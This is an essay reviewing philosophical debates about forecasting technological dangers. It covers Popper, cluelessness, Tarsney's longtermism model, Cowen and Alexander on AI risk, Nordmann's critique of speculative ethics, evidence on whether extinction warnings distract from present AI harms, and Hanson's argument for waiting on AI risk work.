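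A low hit rate is therefore a weaker objection to warnings than to promises, but overconfidence is a serious objection to both. Someone who says a catastrophe is 90% likely when the true figure is 18% may persuade a government to spend far too much on preventing it, or to accept countermeasures that do more harm than the catastrophe would. As Muehlhauser reads them, Kahn and Wiener expected about twice as many innovations as arrived, even though their list was mostly about what technology could do, which seems to be the easier kind of forecast.

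Forecasts of some dangers depend less on guesses about society than others do. Biology largely determines how easily an engineered virus spreads, though not whether anyone will release it. The record suggests that warnings based mainly on what a technology can physically do deserve more trust than detailed stories about how people will live with it.

None of these scorings measures the developments that forecasters failed to mention. A forecaster who makes ten correct predictions but misses the one technology that kills a million people still scores 100%. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post considered such omissions the worst failing of futurism, and gave home computers, the web and antibiotics as examples. Somebody replied that a 1946 story by Murray Leinster had described networked home computers, and was told that there are so many such stories that one of them will fit almost any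 invention.

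## Can we act well on a future we cannot foresee?

The records of old forecasts show how often people have been right. Some philosophers argue that no amount of practice could remove certain limits on what people can foresee, or on the good they can do by acting on it. If they are right, it hardly matters whether Kurzweil's predictions scored 7% or 86%.

### Popper's case against predicting history

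In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the belief that social scientists can discover where history is going, as he thought Marx had tried to do. His argument has three main steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

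Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that we cannot predict this growth, so there can be no science of history that forecasts as physics does. He thought even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept the first premise. The second rests on the point that anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it, which Deutsch later applied to solutions.

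That is true of the content of a discovery, but people who don't know how to solve a problem can sometimes predict that somebody will. Kurzweil, for example, didn't have to write a chess program to forecast correctly that one would beat the best human player.

The conclusion is also broader than the first two steps justify. If knowledge influences history without wholly determining it, the argument covers only the parts of history that depend on discoveries nobody has made yet. Popper accepted this. He thought economists, for example, could predict what would happen under stated conditions, and denied only that anyone could predict developments that new knowledge might affect. An article in Mises Wire mentions the objection that Marx described tendencies rather than inevitable events, in which case Popper was wrong to make him a target.

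Many warnings about technology are conditional in this way. One such warning is that if laboratories sell made-to-order DNA without checking who is buying it, an attack with an engineered virus becomes more likely. Giving this warning doesn't require predicting whether laboratories will check, or what biologists will discover by 2060.

Popper's argument is also compatible with bounds on what is possible. Nobody knows what spacecraft people will build in a thousand years, but if current physics is right, none of them will travel faster than light. Such bounds are only as reliable as the science behind them, as Admiral Leahy's mistake about the atomic bomb shows.

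Popper's argument is therefore a serious objection to claims to know what society will be like in 2080, but not to the view that an engineered epidemic is possible and that some precautions are cheap. It also doesn't support optimism.

### Could unforeseen effects outweigh the intended ones?

Even someone who foresees a danger correctly may not know how to act well, because actions have effects that nobody intends. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman used this point to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman and cannot know that Adolf Hitler will be one of her distant descendants. Lenman argued that if only consequences matter, people have almost no idea which of their actions are right. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply the argument to Hitler himself.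 The Holocaust also changed who would be born later, so a consequentialist would have to say that it is almost impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly, which is absurd.

The Oxford philosopher Greaves showed in *Cluelessness* how even a trivial act can have effects we cannot foresee. A man who stops to help an old woman across the road slightly delays her, himself and the people they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds changes which child they conceive. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of the man stopping to help.

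Greaves pointed out that such effects reach more people with each generation, rather than fading with time as some philosophers have hoped. We also can't rely on the good and bad effects to cancel out, though others have hoped they would. Suppose an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm, independently of the others. The total will on average be about 80 units above or below zero. With a million effects, it will be about 800 units above or below. An intended benefit of one unit would make little difference to whether the act turned out well. Greaves concluded that for any two acts, nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one of them will actually have better results.

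But people can choose sensibly without that confidence. If two envelopes each contain a random sum of up to a million dollars, and one has an extra ten-dollar note, the envelope with the note is the better choice, even though its chance of containing more money is barely above 50%. Similarly, for every story in which helping the old woman leads to a dictator's birth, there is an equally plausible story in which failing to help her does. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, so the foreseeable benefit of helping her decides the choice. The forum post *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, which shares its title with Lenman's paper, makes the same reply, and adds that what matters is a separate question from whether people can reliably track it.

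Lenman objected that this reply relies on the principle of indifference, the rule of treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The rule can contradict itself. Suppose someone takes a book from a shelf you have never seen. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of a red book is one half, but if they are red, blue, green and so on, the chance is much lower. Greaves accepted that the rule doesn't always work, but thought it clearly did for stories that mirror each other exactly. She added that scientists need something like it to draw conclusions from medical trials.

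Greaves was more worried about cases where the reasons on both sides are real but don't mirror each other. Charity evaluators have recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, mainly because it prevents deaths among children under five. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and people disagree about whether a larger population is good. Some critics fear that foreign aid makes citizens less likely to demand healthcare from their own governments. Either effect could be larger than the direct benefit, and Greaves saw no reason to assume that the arguments balance.

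Early work on a dangerous technology can raise the same problem. A published study of how someone might engineer a virus could help a government prepare a vaccine, but it could also give an attacker the idea. Both outcomes are possible, but they may not be equally likely or important.

Greaves considered whether people in this position should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose publishing the study would do 10 units of good on balance by one reasonable estimate, and 10 units of harm by another. A lenient rule would let the researcher either publish or not, because neither choice is worse on both estimates, while a strict rule would forbid both choices, because each is worse on one of them. Greaves also allowed that a sceptic might be right that people should settle on a single probability and act on it.

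None of these views favours doing nothing, since inaction has unforeseen effects too. The problem is most serious for work whose likely side effects could reverse its benefit. It would be much less serious for a hospital that stores extra masks, because the masks have no obvious comparable use to an attacker.

### How long does a benefit last?

An action can succeed and still do little lasting good if later events cancel the benefit. Tarsney set out to measure this problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future, which Tarsney takes to begin a thousand years from now.

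In the simplest case, an action produces a benefit worth *v* per year until something cancels it. Let *r* be the hazard rate, the chance per year that a cancelling event happens, given that none has happened yet. If *r* is constant, the chance that the benefit survives for *t* years is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Multiplying *v* by that chance and adding up over all future years gives

expected total = ∫₀<sup>∞</sup> *v* *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> d*t* = *v*/*r*

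The expected total is 100*v* if *r* is 0.01 and 1000*v* if *r* is 0.001. A benefit can therefore still have value in the distant future, but its total is limited by how long it can be expected to last.

A benefit can end because people lose the improvement or because they would have had it by then anyway. Suppose that researchers persuade governments to adopt a safety rule. If each year there is a 1% chance that governments will abandon the rule and a 4% chance that they would have adopted it without the researchers, *r* is about 0.05. The researchers' work is then worth 20*v*, even though the rule lasts a hundred years on average. Anyone who claims a large benefit from early work therefore has to explain why nobody else would have done it soon afterwards. How soon others would have done it also matters for whether to start now or wait.

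In his full model, Tarsney compares spending $1 million on a public health programme, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on research to prevent human extinction. His assumptions about the research are deliberately pessimistic. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, it would raise the chance by about two in a hundred trillion.

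In one version of the model, people stay on Earth and the value of civilisation remains constant. In the other, they begin to settle other star systems a thousand years from now and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. The region they occupy and the population it can support grow with the cube of time, although growth slows once they have filled the Milky Way. The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programme.

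| Chance of a cancelling event per year | If people stay on Earth | If people settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 47 million |

If people stay on Earth, a hazard rate ten times lower makes the research ten times more valuable, as in the simple case. If they settle the stars and the annual benefit grows with the cube of time, the expected total is proportional to 1/*r*<sup>4</sup>, where *r* is the hazard rate, so a rate ten times lower can make the research ten thousand times more valuable. In that case, the research beats the health programme if cancelling events happen less than about once every 7,400 years. If people stay on Earth, such events must happen less than once every 83 million years, which Tarsney considered a very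 demanding condition.

But that condition depends heavily on his pessimistic assumptions. If $1 million lowered the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually supported a hundred times as much value as it does now, the research would still be the better choice even if a cancelling event happened about every 170 years. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers.

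### Small chances of enormous benefits

Since nobody knows the hazard rate, Tarsney also averaged over several possible values. In the simple case, suppose there is a 99% chance that *r* is 0.01 and a 1% chance that it is 0.00001. The expected total is 0.99 × 100*v* + 0.01 × 100,000*v*, or 1,099*v*. About 91% of that comes from the lower rate, which has only a 1% chance of being correct.

In the full model, Tarsney gave a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that there will be no more than about one cancelling event every million years. With his other pessimistic assumptions unchanged, these chances made the research 47 times as valuable as the health programme. He then added a one-in-a-million chance that the settlers will use the energy of whole stars to run vast numbers of happy simulated minds. That made the research at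 least 158 billion times as valuable, and nearly all of that value came from a combination of events with a probability of one in a trillion.

Many people feel that a decision shouldn't depend on such a remote possibility, and philosophers call being willing to let it "fanaticism". But there is no agreed rule for ignoring small probabilities, and Tarsney did not settle whether to ignore them. The probabilities are also hard to defend. One anonymous reviewer thought the chance of simulated minds on that scale might be as low as 10<sup>−1000</sup>. Tarsney considered this overconfident but admitted he couldn't prove it.

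He also raised a doubt unrelated to small probabilities. Humanity might survive for millions of years but keep moving between good and bad societies, so that its survival would be worth little on average. He thought the good and bad were unlikely to balance almost exactly, but he had no direct evidence about the average.

People who want to prepare for dangers a few decades away don't need to resolve any of this. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an engineered epidemic will kill ten million people in 2060, and that a programme could halve that chance. The programme would save 50,000 lives on average, without counting anyone born after the epidemic. Judging whether it is worth its cost requires roughly accurate estimates, which is a more ordinary problem than predicting the fate of civilisation in a million years.

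### Does not knowing mean that we are safe?

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog that nobody could foresee what AI would do to society. He thought most people alive had grown up in an unusually stable period, with American dominance and little radical change in technology, and that AI was ending it. He compared AI to the printing press, whose effects nobody at the time could have predicted. In his view, extinction was one distant possibility among many, and people should be agnostic about all of them.

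Cowen also distrusted long chains of reasoning that predict disaster. It is easier to describe how something could be destroyed than how millions of people will adapt to it, so he expected people who reason about the future from scratch to become gloomier the longer they do it. This resembles Deutsch's argument about unforeseeable solutions.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Cowen had moved from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine", which he called the safe uncertainty fallacy. If astronomers saw an enormous alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it would do, but that would not be a reason to relax. Alexander argued that someone who knows nothing about whether a statement is true should give it a 50% chance, and that anyone who gives a much lower figure needs specific evidence.

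He also questioned whether history could provide that evidence. One could point out that no major invention since agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk close to zero, or that when a more intelligent human species appeared, the earlier one eventually died out, which suggests a risk close to 100%. Ignorance does not help anyone choose between these comparisons.

Alexander was right that ignorance is no reason to expect safety. But his figure of 50% isn't a good estimate of the risk, since it depends on dividing the future into "disaster" and "no disaster", much as the chance of a red book depended on how one listed the colours. Cowen's argument has the same weakness, because the number of futures people can think of doesn't determine the probability of any outcome. If someone lists a hundred possible futures, each may look unlikely, but thirty of them could end in disaster.

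Cowen's better argument didn't depend on AI being safe. He thought the stable period was ending with or without AI, so people could not choose to keep the world as it was. If Americans slowed down, China might develop the technology first. AI might also help with other existential risks. These are good reasons to doubt that caution is always the safer choice. But they depend on forecasts about China, international cooperation and the benefits of AI, and someone who is agnostic about every scenario should be agnostic about those too.

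Cowen still supported work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, and had funded some of it. So he thought preparation could be useful even though he considered prediction futile. He disagreed with Alexander mainly about how worried people should be, and therefore about how much they should give up for safety.

### Acting without a prediction

People who don't trust detailed forecasts can try to help the next few generations respond to whatever happens. They might improve cooperation between countries, spread accurate information or support education, while dealing with the dangers they can already see. Some people compare humanity to a five-year-old who wants to succeed in life. The child should learn good habits and avoid being hit by a car, but shouldn't worry yet about the job market or arguments with a future spouse.

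This approach is useful against dangers nobody has thought of, but it can backfire, because people with better education and technology may create new dangers faster. Tarsney suspected that reforms of institutions and values would have a higher hazard rate than work to prevent extinction, since people can reverse a reform or might have introduced it later anyway. At a rate of 2% a year, a reform is worth 50*v*. That may be too little to justify the reform by its effects on the far future, but it could be more than enough if the danger is thirty years away.

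We can also explore several futures without deciding which one will happen, as the planners at Shell did before the oil embargo. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) reviewed ways of doing this for AI. He did not think any method could reliably predict AI's future, but he thought some could reduce surprise and give people a shared language for discussing which futures to avoid. He was wary of fiction because writers have to entertain and often portray AI as robots. A survey of experts shows what they believe now, and they could all be wrong in the same way.

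Avin preferred workshops and role-plays, as long as they were realistic and drew on data and on several fields. His work led to a role-play about AI called *Intelligence Rising*. One advantage is that participants have to respond to one another's decisions, which forecasters often forget to consider. But choosing participants is difficult. A small group may share blind spots, and a large one with a broad topic can become unmanageable. It is also hard to know whether such exercises work, because participants may feel better prepared, but only a real crisis would show whether they make better decisions.

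Hanson was more doubtful about how much anyone can change the future. In *Humanity Can’t Steer Its Future Much*, he introduced "Look Hard, Then Steer Slightly", his entry for a 2014 essay contest run by FQXi, which promotes research on foundational questions. He compared humanity to someone clinging to a log in a fast river at night. That person should look for rocks directly ahead and swim around them, rather than dream about a better river or swim towards the most attractive spot without checking whether it is within reach.

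Hanson thought people should begin by working out what will happen if they do nothing, because they will probably do very little. There is no world government, and organisations rarely plan more than ten years ahead. He also claimed that today's world is almost what it would have been if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence the future. That is hard to test, since nobody can rerun history without their efforts. The forum post *Reflecting on steering pitfalls and history* says Karnofsky also thought that attempts to steer society towards a better future had a poor record, but argues that he took far too narrow a view of history.

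Hanson's method still requires some foresight, because a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts also depends on future discoveries. He accepted that foreseeing dangers was the hard part, but thought that deciding how to avoid them was easy. That is true of some dangers, but not of the virus study, because publishing it could help both defenders and attackers.

His preference for small corrections does have an advantage when forecasts are poor, since a government that changes course slightly can usually change back if the danger turns out to be imaginary. But if the danger is real and arrives quickly, a small correction may not be enough by the time people can see it clearly.

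## Does speculation waste attention that present problems need?

Exploring possible futures takes time and money that people could spend on problems they already have. In the 2000s, philosophers argued about this trade-off in nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) and human enhancement (using technology to extend people's physical and mental powers). Early critics thought ethicists were responding too slowly to rapid progress in nanotechnology. Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, writes that ethicists caught up and that other critics then accused them of studying the wrong things. In 2009, Alfred Nordmann and Arie Rip wrote that "most nanoethics is too futuristic". They thought ethicists paid too much attention to devices that could read people's thoughts, and too little to smaller developments already under way.

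### From "if" to "then"

Two years earlier, Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) had set out the full case against speculative ethics. He found that many people who write about future technology begin with something that might happen, then treat it as certain and conclude that its consequences need attention now. For example, a writer might argue that if engineers could connect brains directly to machines, someone might use the machines to read minds, so we need to protect the privacy of thoughts. Readers who then start drafting privacy laws are no longer asking whether anyone can build such machines.

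Nordmann did not object to every conditional statement about the future. He accepted, for example, the statement that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if global warming continues at its current rate. People responded to it by asking whether the trend would continue and how to stop it, rather than by working out an ethics for life under water.

He had three objections to the "if and then" pattern. It depends on people accepting predictions without good evidence. It wastes ethical concern, which he considered scarce, on things that may never happen. And it leads people to ask questions that he thought made no sense.

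His best example of credulity comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. In 2002, paralysed patients could spell words on a screen at 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could do so at 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute. According to the minutes, similar progress might allow communication at about the speed of natural speech by 2020. But two measurements are a poor basis for predicting future progress. Rising by the same amount each year, the speed would have reached about 22 letters a minute by 2020, compared with about 180,000 if it had kept multiplying by twenty every four years.

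Nordmann was less convincing about AI. In 2006, Bostrom had written that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false, and so should also consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of treating the two possibilities as equally likely just because neither was certain, and compared this to the way creationists demand absolute proof of evolution. But Bostrom's conclusion only requires the chance of human-level AI by 2050 to be too large to ignore. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which makes it a poor example of an "incredible" future.

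The objection about credulity is still a good one, because it gives readers a reason to go back and check the "if". But it can't be used to predict which possibilities will fail that check, and Nordmann sometimes wrote as though he already knew.

### Is it murder to oppose research on ageing?

Life extension shows how the pattern can turn a possibility into a duty. Nordmann accepted that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objected to a shortened version, in which anyone who doubts that research will soon bring immortality is already complicit in murder. In that version the doubter is guilty however unlikely the research is to succeed, even though nobody can withhold a treatment that doesn't exist.

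Accusing people who oppose research on ageing of murder ignores the research's chance of success, and whether they are right to oppose it depends on that chance. Suppose a research programme has a 0.1% chance of saving a million lives, so that it would save 1,000 on average. If the same money would save 5,000 people through existing medicine, opposing the programme is the better choice. If the chance of success were 1%, the programme would save 10,000 on average, and opposing it would be the worse choice.

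Nordmann seems to have written the accusation of murder himself. He quoted Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, as seeing no difference between preventing deaths through medicine and preventing them by defeating ageing. De Grey's claim is about how valuable success would be, and he could make it without calling his critics murderers. The example illustrates the mistake well, but it is weak evidence that people make it.

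### Can we judge lives we cannot imagine?

When Nordmann objected that some questions make no sense, he was criticizing plans to remove human limits altogether. He argued that we cannot imagine ourselves as something other than we are. Someone can wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould because she knows what it is to practise and improve, but nobody has a standpoint from which to judge whether humanity would be better if more people were like Gandhi. Nordmann thought supporters of enhancement avoid this difficulty by treating a person as a machine with separate settings, such as lifespan and memory, and assuming higher settings are better.

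This is a fair warning against assuming that a longer or cleverer life must be a better one, but it isn't a good reason to refuse to discuss life extension. We can see that longer lives would mean a larger population if births stayed the same, without imagining what it is like to be 300 years old. The objection is even weaker against warnings of harm, because a person killed by an engineered virus dies as an ordinary human being, and we know why that is bad.

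### Study the promises, or wait?

Nordmann described two alternatives to speculative ethics. Ethicists can study what is already happening while scientists develop a technology, including whether the scientists make honest promises and who gets the research money. Or they can wait for the technology to cause an actual problem.

He was most interested in how visions of the future affect the present. If a laboratory receives money because its staff promise to end ageing, an ethicist can ask now, without forecasting life in 2100, whether the promise is credible and whether it addresses a problem people recognise. The same questions apply to warnings, since people who warn of distant dangers also ask for money and attention.

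Looking at the present can also reveal problems that more exciting ones hide. While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read thoughts, doctors were already using deep brain stimulation, in which a device acts directly on the brain to relieve tremors or severe depression. Nordmann found its influence on movement and mood both amazing and disturbing. The treatment already raised questions about dependence and control.

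Nordmann's example of waiting was the toxicity of nanoparticles, which eventually gave ethicists a real problem to discuss. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* quotes Vicki Colvin, a nanotechnologist at Rice University, on how little anyone had done about it. In 2002, her team found no toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials, although the field produced more than 12,000 citations a year. That supports his claim that people were neglecting a present danger. But it doesn't show that speculation caused the neglect, because philosophers who stopped writing about immortality would not have done toxicology studies instead.

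The example also shows the risk of waiting, since scientists were making the materials before anyone had studied whether they were poisonous. *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña, 2022) discusses the general problem, called the Collingridge dilemma. People can influence a technology most easily early on, when they know least about its effects. By the time they know more, it may be too well established to change easily.

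### Does the size of the danger matter more?

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that whether an issue is speculative is beside the point. She thought ethicists should work on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, even if other issues are more current or more likely to arise. She argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics.

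The ethicists John Weckert and James Moor wanted to limit precautions to "credible" threats. Roache, another ethicist, objected that ordinary cost-benefit analysis sometimes recommends preparing for very unlikely events. A 0.1% chance of losing a billion dollars has an expected cost of a million dollars, while a 1% chance of losing a million dollars has an expected cost of only ten thousand. Someone who considers only the likelier loss will therefore ignore an expected cost a hundred times larger.

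Roache's argument is a good answer to the view that ethicists should keep to present problems, because Roache accepts that attention is scarce and explains how to divide it. But ethicists still need evidence, because they can't do the calculation if they have no idea whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.0001%. Roache shows that low probability is not enough to dismiss a danger, but Nordmann can still reply that many writers never try to find out how low the probability is.

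*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) applied a similar argument to AI. In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Price, a Cambridge philosopher, replied that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per launch, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

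Price estimated that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in every ten million flights, and suggested this as a very rough upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. Even that risk would mean an average of 800 deaths in a population of eight billion. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%, which is 12,000 times higher than Price's limit. So even people who think the danger is greatly exaggerated may have reason to want it studied.

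The obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answered that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny. But the Challenger engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas AI researchers are warning about machines nobody has built. Price acknowledged this difference. His principle is a good reason to examine a danger before dismissing it, but we can't use it to decide how much more attention the danger deserves after that.

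### Speculation that isn't a forecast

Nordmann objected to people who present imaginary examples as foresight, but he did not want to ban the examples themselves. Philosophers have long used them without believing them, as when Descartes imagined a demon who deceives us about everything we see. Nordmann thought people could learn a good deal about themselves by asking whether they would choose their own body and mind if they were free to choose any.

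Grunwald drew a similar line but gave speculation a larger place. He thought people could usefully speculate about future technologies if they made clear what they knew and what they were assuming, but he wanted to call this "explorative" philosophy, not applied ethics. An explorative philosopher might ask what people's wish to live longer reveals about their view of death, but she would not tell a government how to regulate a life-extension drug that nobody has discovered.

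In Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, the line falls between ethical theory and practical advice.

He accepted far-fetched examples as a test of moral theories that are meant to hold even in extreme circumstances, though he thought this assumption needs its own defence. He found unrealistic scenarios harder to justify in applied ethics, and considered them harmful if they divert attention from urgent issues.

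Others think strict limits on speculation would lose something. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, argued that speculation can bring out values that people would otherwise ignore and questions that nobody would otherwise raise. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warned that demanding practical impact from all bioethics could wrongly restrict speculative work. These are reasons to allow some speculation, but they don't show how much attention it deserves.

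Nordmann later extended his criticism to anticipation in general. He argued that talk about the future can make people worse at seeing what is happening now and give them an illusion of control. Urueña agreed with much of this but thought Nordmann had too narrow an idea of anticipation, as preparation based on knowledge of what may come. Urueña distinguished four approaches:

- predicting what is likely to happen, as in a weather forecast
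- choosing a future to reach or avoid and planning accordingly
- exploring several plausible futures without deciding between them
- examining the visions of the future that people already hold, including who produced them and what they take for granted

Nordmann's criticism is strongest against prediction, which Urueña also thought a poor basis for governing new technology. It barely applies to examining existing visions of the future, because that is close to what Nordmann himself recommended. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether to call this work anticipation. They disagree more about exploring several possible futures, which can remind people that they have a choice but still takes time.

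### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

Nordmann assumed, without measuring it, that attention to remote possibilities takes attention away from present problems. The effect depends on whether the total amount of attention is fixed. If a funder has a fixed ten million dollars for the ethics of nanotechnology and spends six million on immortality, four million is left for everything else. But if excitement about immortality persuades the funder to double the budget, there could be more money for toxic particles than before.

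The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated various risks, including present harms such as bias and misinformation. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed their ratings of the present harms.

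| Rating of AI's present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the idea that warnings about existential risk distract people from present harms. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the June experiment, the largest one. The rise of 0.18 points was significant, so if anything the warnings made people slightly more worried about what AI could do in general. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever news items they read.

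This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. But the experiments measured opinions after a few headlines, not after months of news coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between dangers when rating them, as a parliament must when it decides which bill to debate first. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

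*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, makes the same distinction between public opinion and institutions.

The experiments contrast with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Ordinary readers may stay worried about bias while officials and funders turn to other issues.

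Events in 2023 offer a rough check on that possibility. In the spring, leading AI researchers and heads of companies publicly warned of human extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI that October still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November were about subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international processes were better suited to present harms.

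So the warnings did not stop officials and funders from dealing with present harms, but they may have had some effect on the summit's agenda. Nobody knows what would have happened without them. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had made people more interested in all aspects of AI, and money for work on present harms might have grown even faster without the warnings.

Warnings of extinction may also attract less attention than their critics fear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such warnings have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises more when the messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work in advocacy, so they were looking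 for messages that would move people to act. If they are right, campaigners who talk only about extinction are wasting some of their effort, whether or not they draw attention away from other causes.

### Could early warnings make people ignore later ones?

Speculation could also reduce public trust. In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson feared that people would stop listening to repeated alarms about AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) includes a similar concern, that too many unreasonable alarms could make any discussion of existential safety seem inflammatory.

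Suppose, using invented figures, that people have an 80% chance of acting on the first warning of a disaster, and that each false alarm lowers that chance by five percentage points. After nine false alarms, the chance is 35%. If the tenth warning is about a real disaster that would kill a million people unless they act, the false alarms cause 450,000 additional deaths on average. If each false alarm lowers the chance by only half a point, they cause 45,000. The harm from false alarms therefore depends on how quickly people lose trust, and neither Hanson nor *ARCHES* offers a measurement of that for warnings about technology decades away.

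Ehrlich's career suggests that failed warnings may or may not make people stop listening. He kept a large audience for decades after the famines he predicted had failed to arrive, but people also came to cite him routinely as a reason to distrust environmental alarm. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi can't settle the question, because each participant took part only once and the researchers didn't follow up to see whether the warnings came true.

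False alarms are also hard to identify. Someone who gives a disaster a 5% chance expects it not to happen, and is not wrong when it doesn't. The public may still remember the warning as a mistake, especially if newspapers left out the 5%. People who want to keep the public's trust therefore have a practical reason to state probabilities and say what would change their minds.

Fear of sounding alarmist can also distort research. *ARCHES* cites an argument that climate scientists may understate their estimates of risk to protect their reputations, and another that such pressures can affect which problems scientists choose to study. Keeping quiet until a danger is certain would prevent false alarms, but it would also suppress some correct warnings.

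Hanson worries about public alarm, but much early work on a danger doesn't require any. A few researchers can study how an engineered virus might spread, or how an AI system might escape control, without telling the public that disaster is close. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, they will have wasted their own time and their funders' money, but the public will have no false alarm to remember.

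## Should work on a distant danger start now or wait?

Researchers can avoid raising false alarms by studying a danger quietly, but they could also leave the work until later, when they may have more knowledge and money. Hanson argued in detail for waiting in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts and a 2022 essay. His reasons concerned AI, but most apply to any danger that may be decades away.

### Hanson's case for waiting

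Hanson expected AI to become a large part of the world and to deserve a lot of effort eventually. He wanted a few people to think about it at all times, if only to ask whether it was time to do more. He said a dozen might be enough, or a hundred if the work also interested academics for other reasons.

His main reason for waiting was that people will know more later. In 2019, nobody knew how engineers would build advanced AI or how it would fit into the economy, so early researchers could easily work on the wrong problem. He also argued in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that money invested now instead of spent on analysis will pay for far more analysis later.

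He also thought that people need a concrete design before they can usefully anticipate what will go wrong with it. Engineers planning a nuclear power plant ask what would happen if a particular strut broke or pipe burst, and they also consider combinations of failures. Most of these failures never happen, so the engineers are preparing for imaginary problems, but they can do this because they have a specific plan. Nobody could do the same with only a vague idea of a power plant.

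Finally, Hanson expected warning signs, because most systems fail often and on a small scale before they fail on a large one. A car crash kills few people, for example, so it was safe to wait for some crashes before working out how to prevent them. He accepted that a few problems might give no such warning, but he doubted that people had to deal with many big ones before seeing any concrete sign of them.

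He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war, social media addiction and invasions of privacy by the police. They could have done almost nothing useful. At best, someone might have said that rivals are sometimes better off if they agree not to build a weapon.

The example is convincing because the first atomic bomb was still 945 years away. The same argument would be much less convincing if it were about physicists in 1935. Hanson's case for waiting therefore depends on how far away the danger is. He estimated in 2019, before most of the recent progress in AI, that human-level AI was at least a century away.

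### Why lumpiness matters so much

A long average wait doesn't rule out an early surprise. The chance of one depends on how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps.

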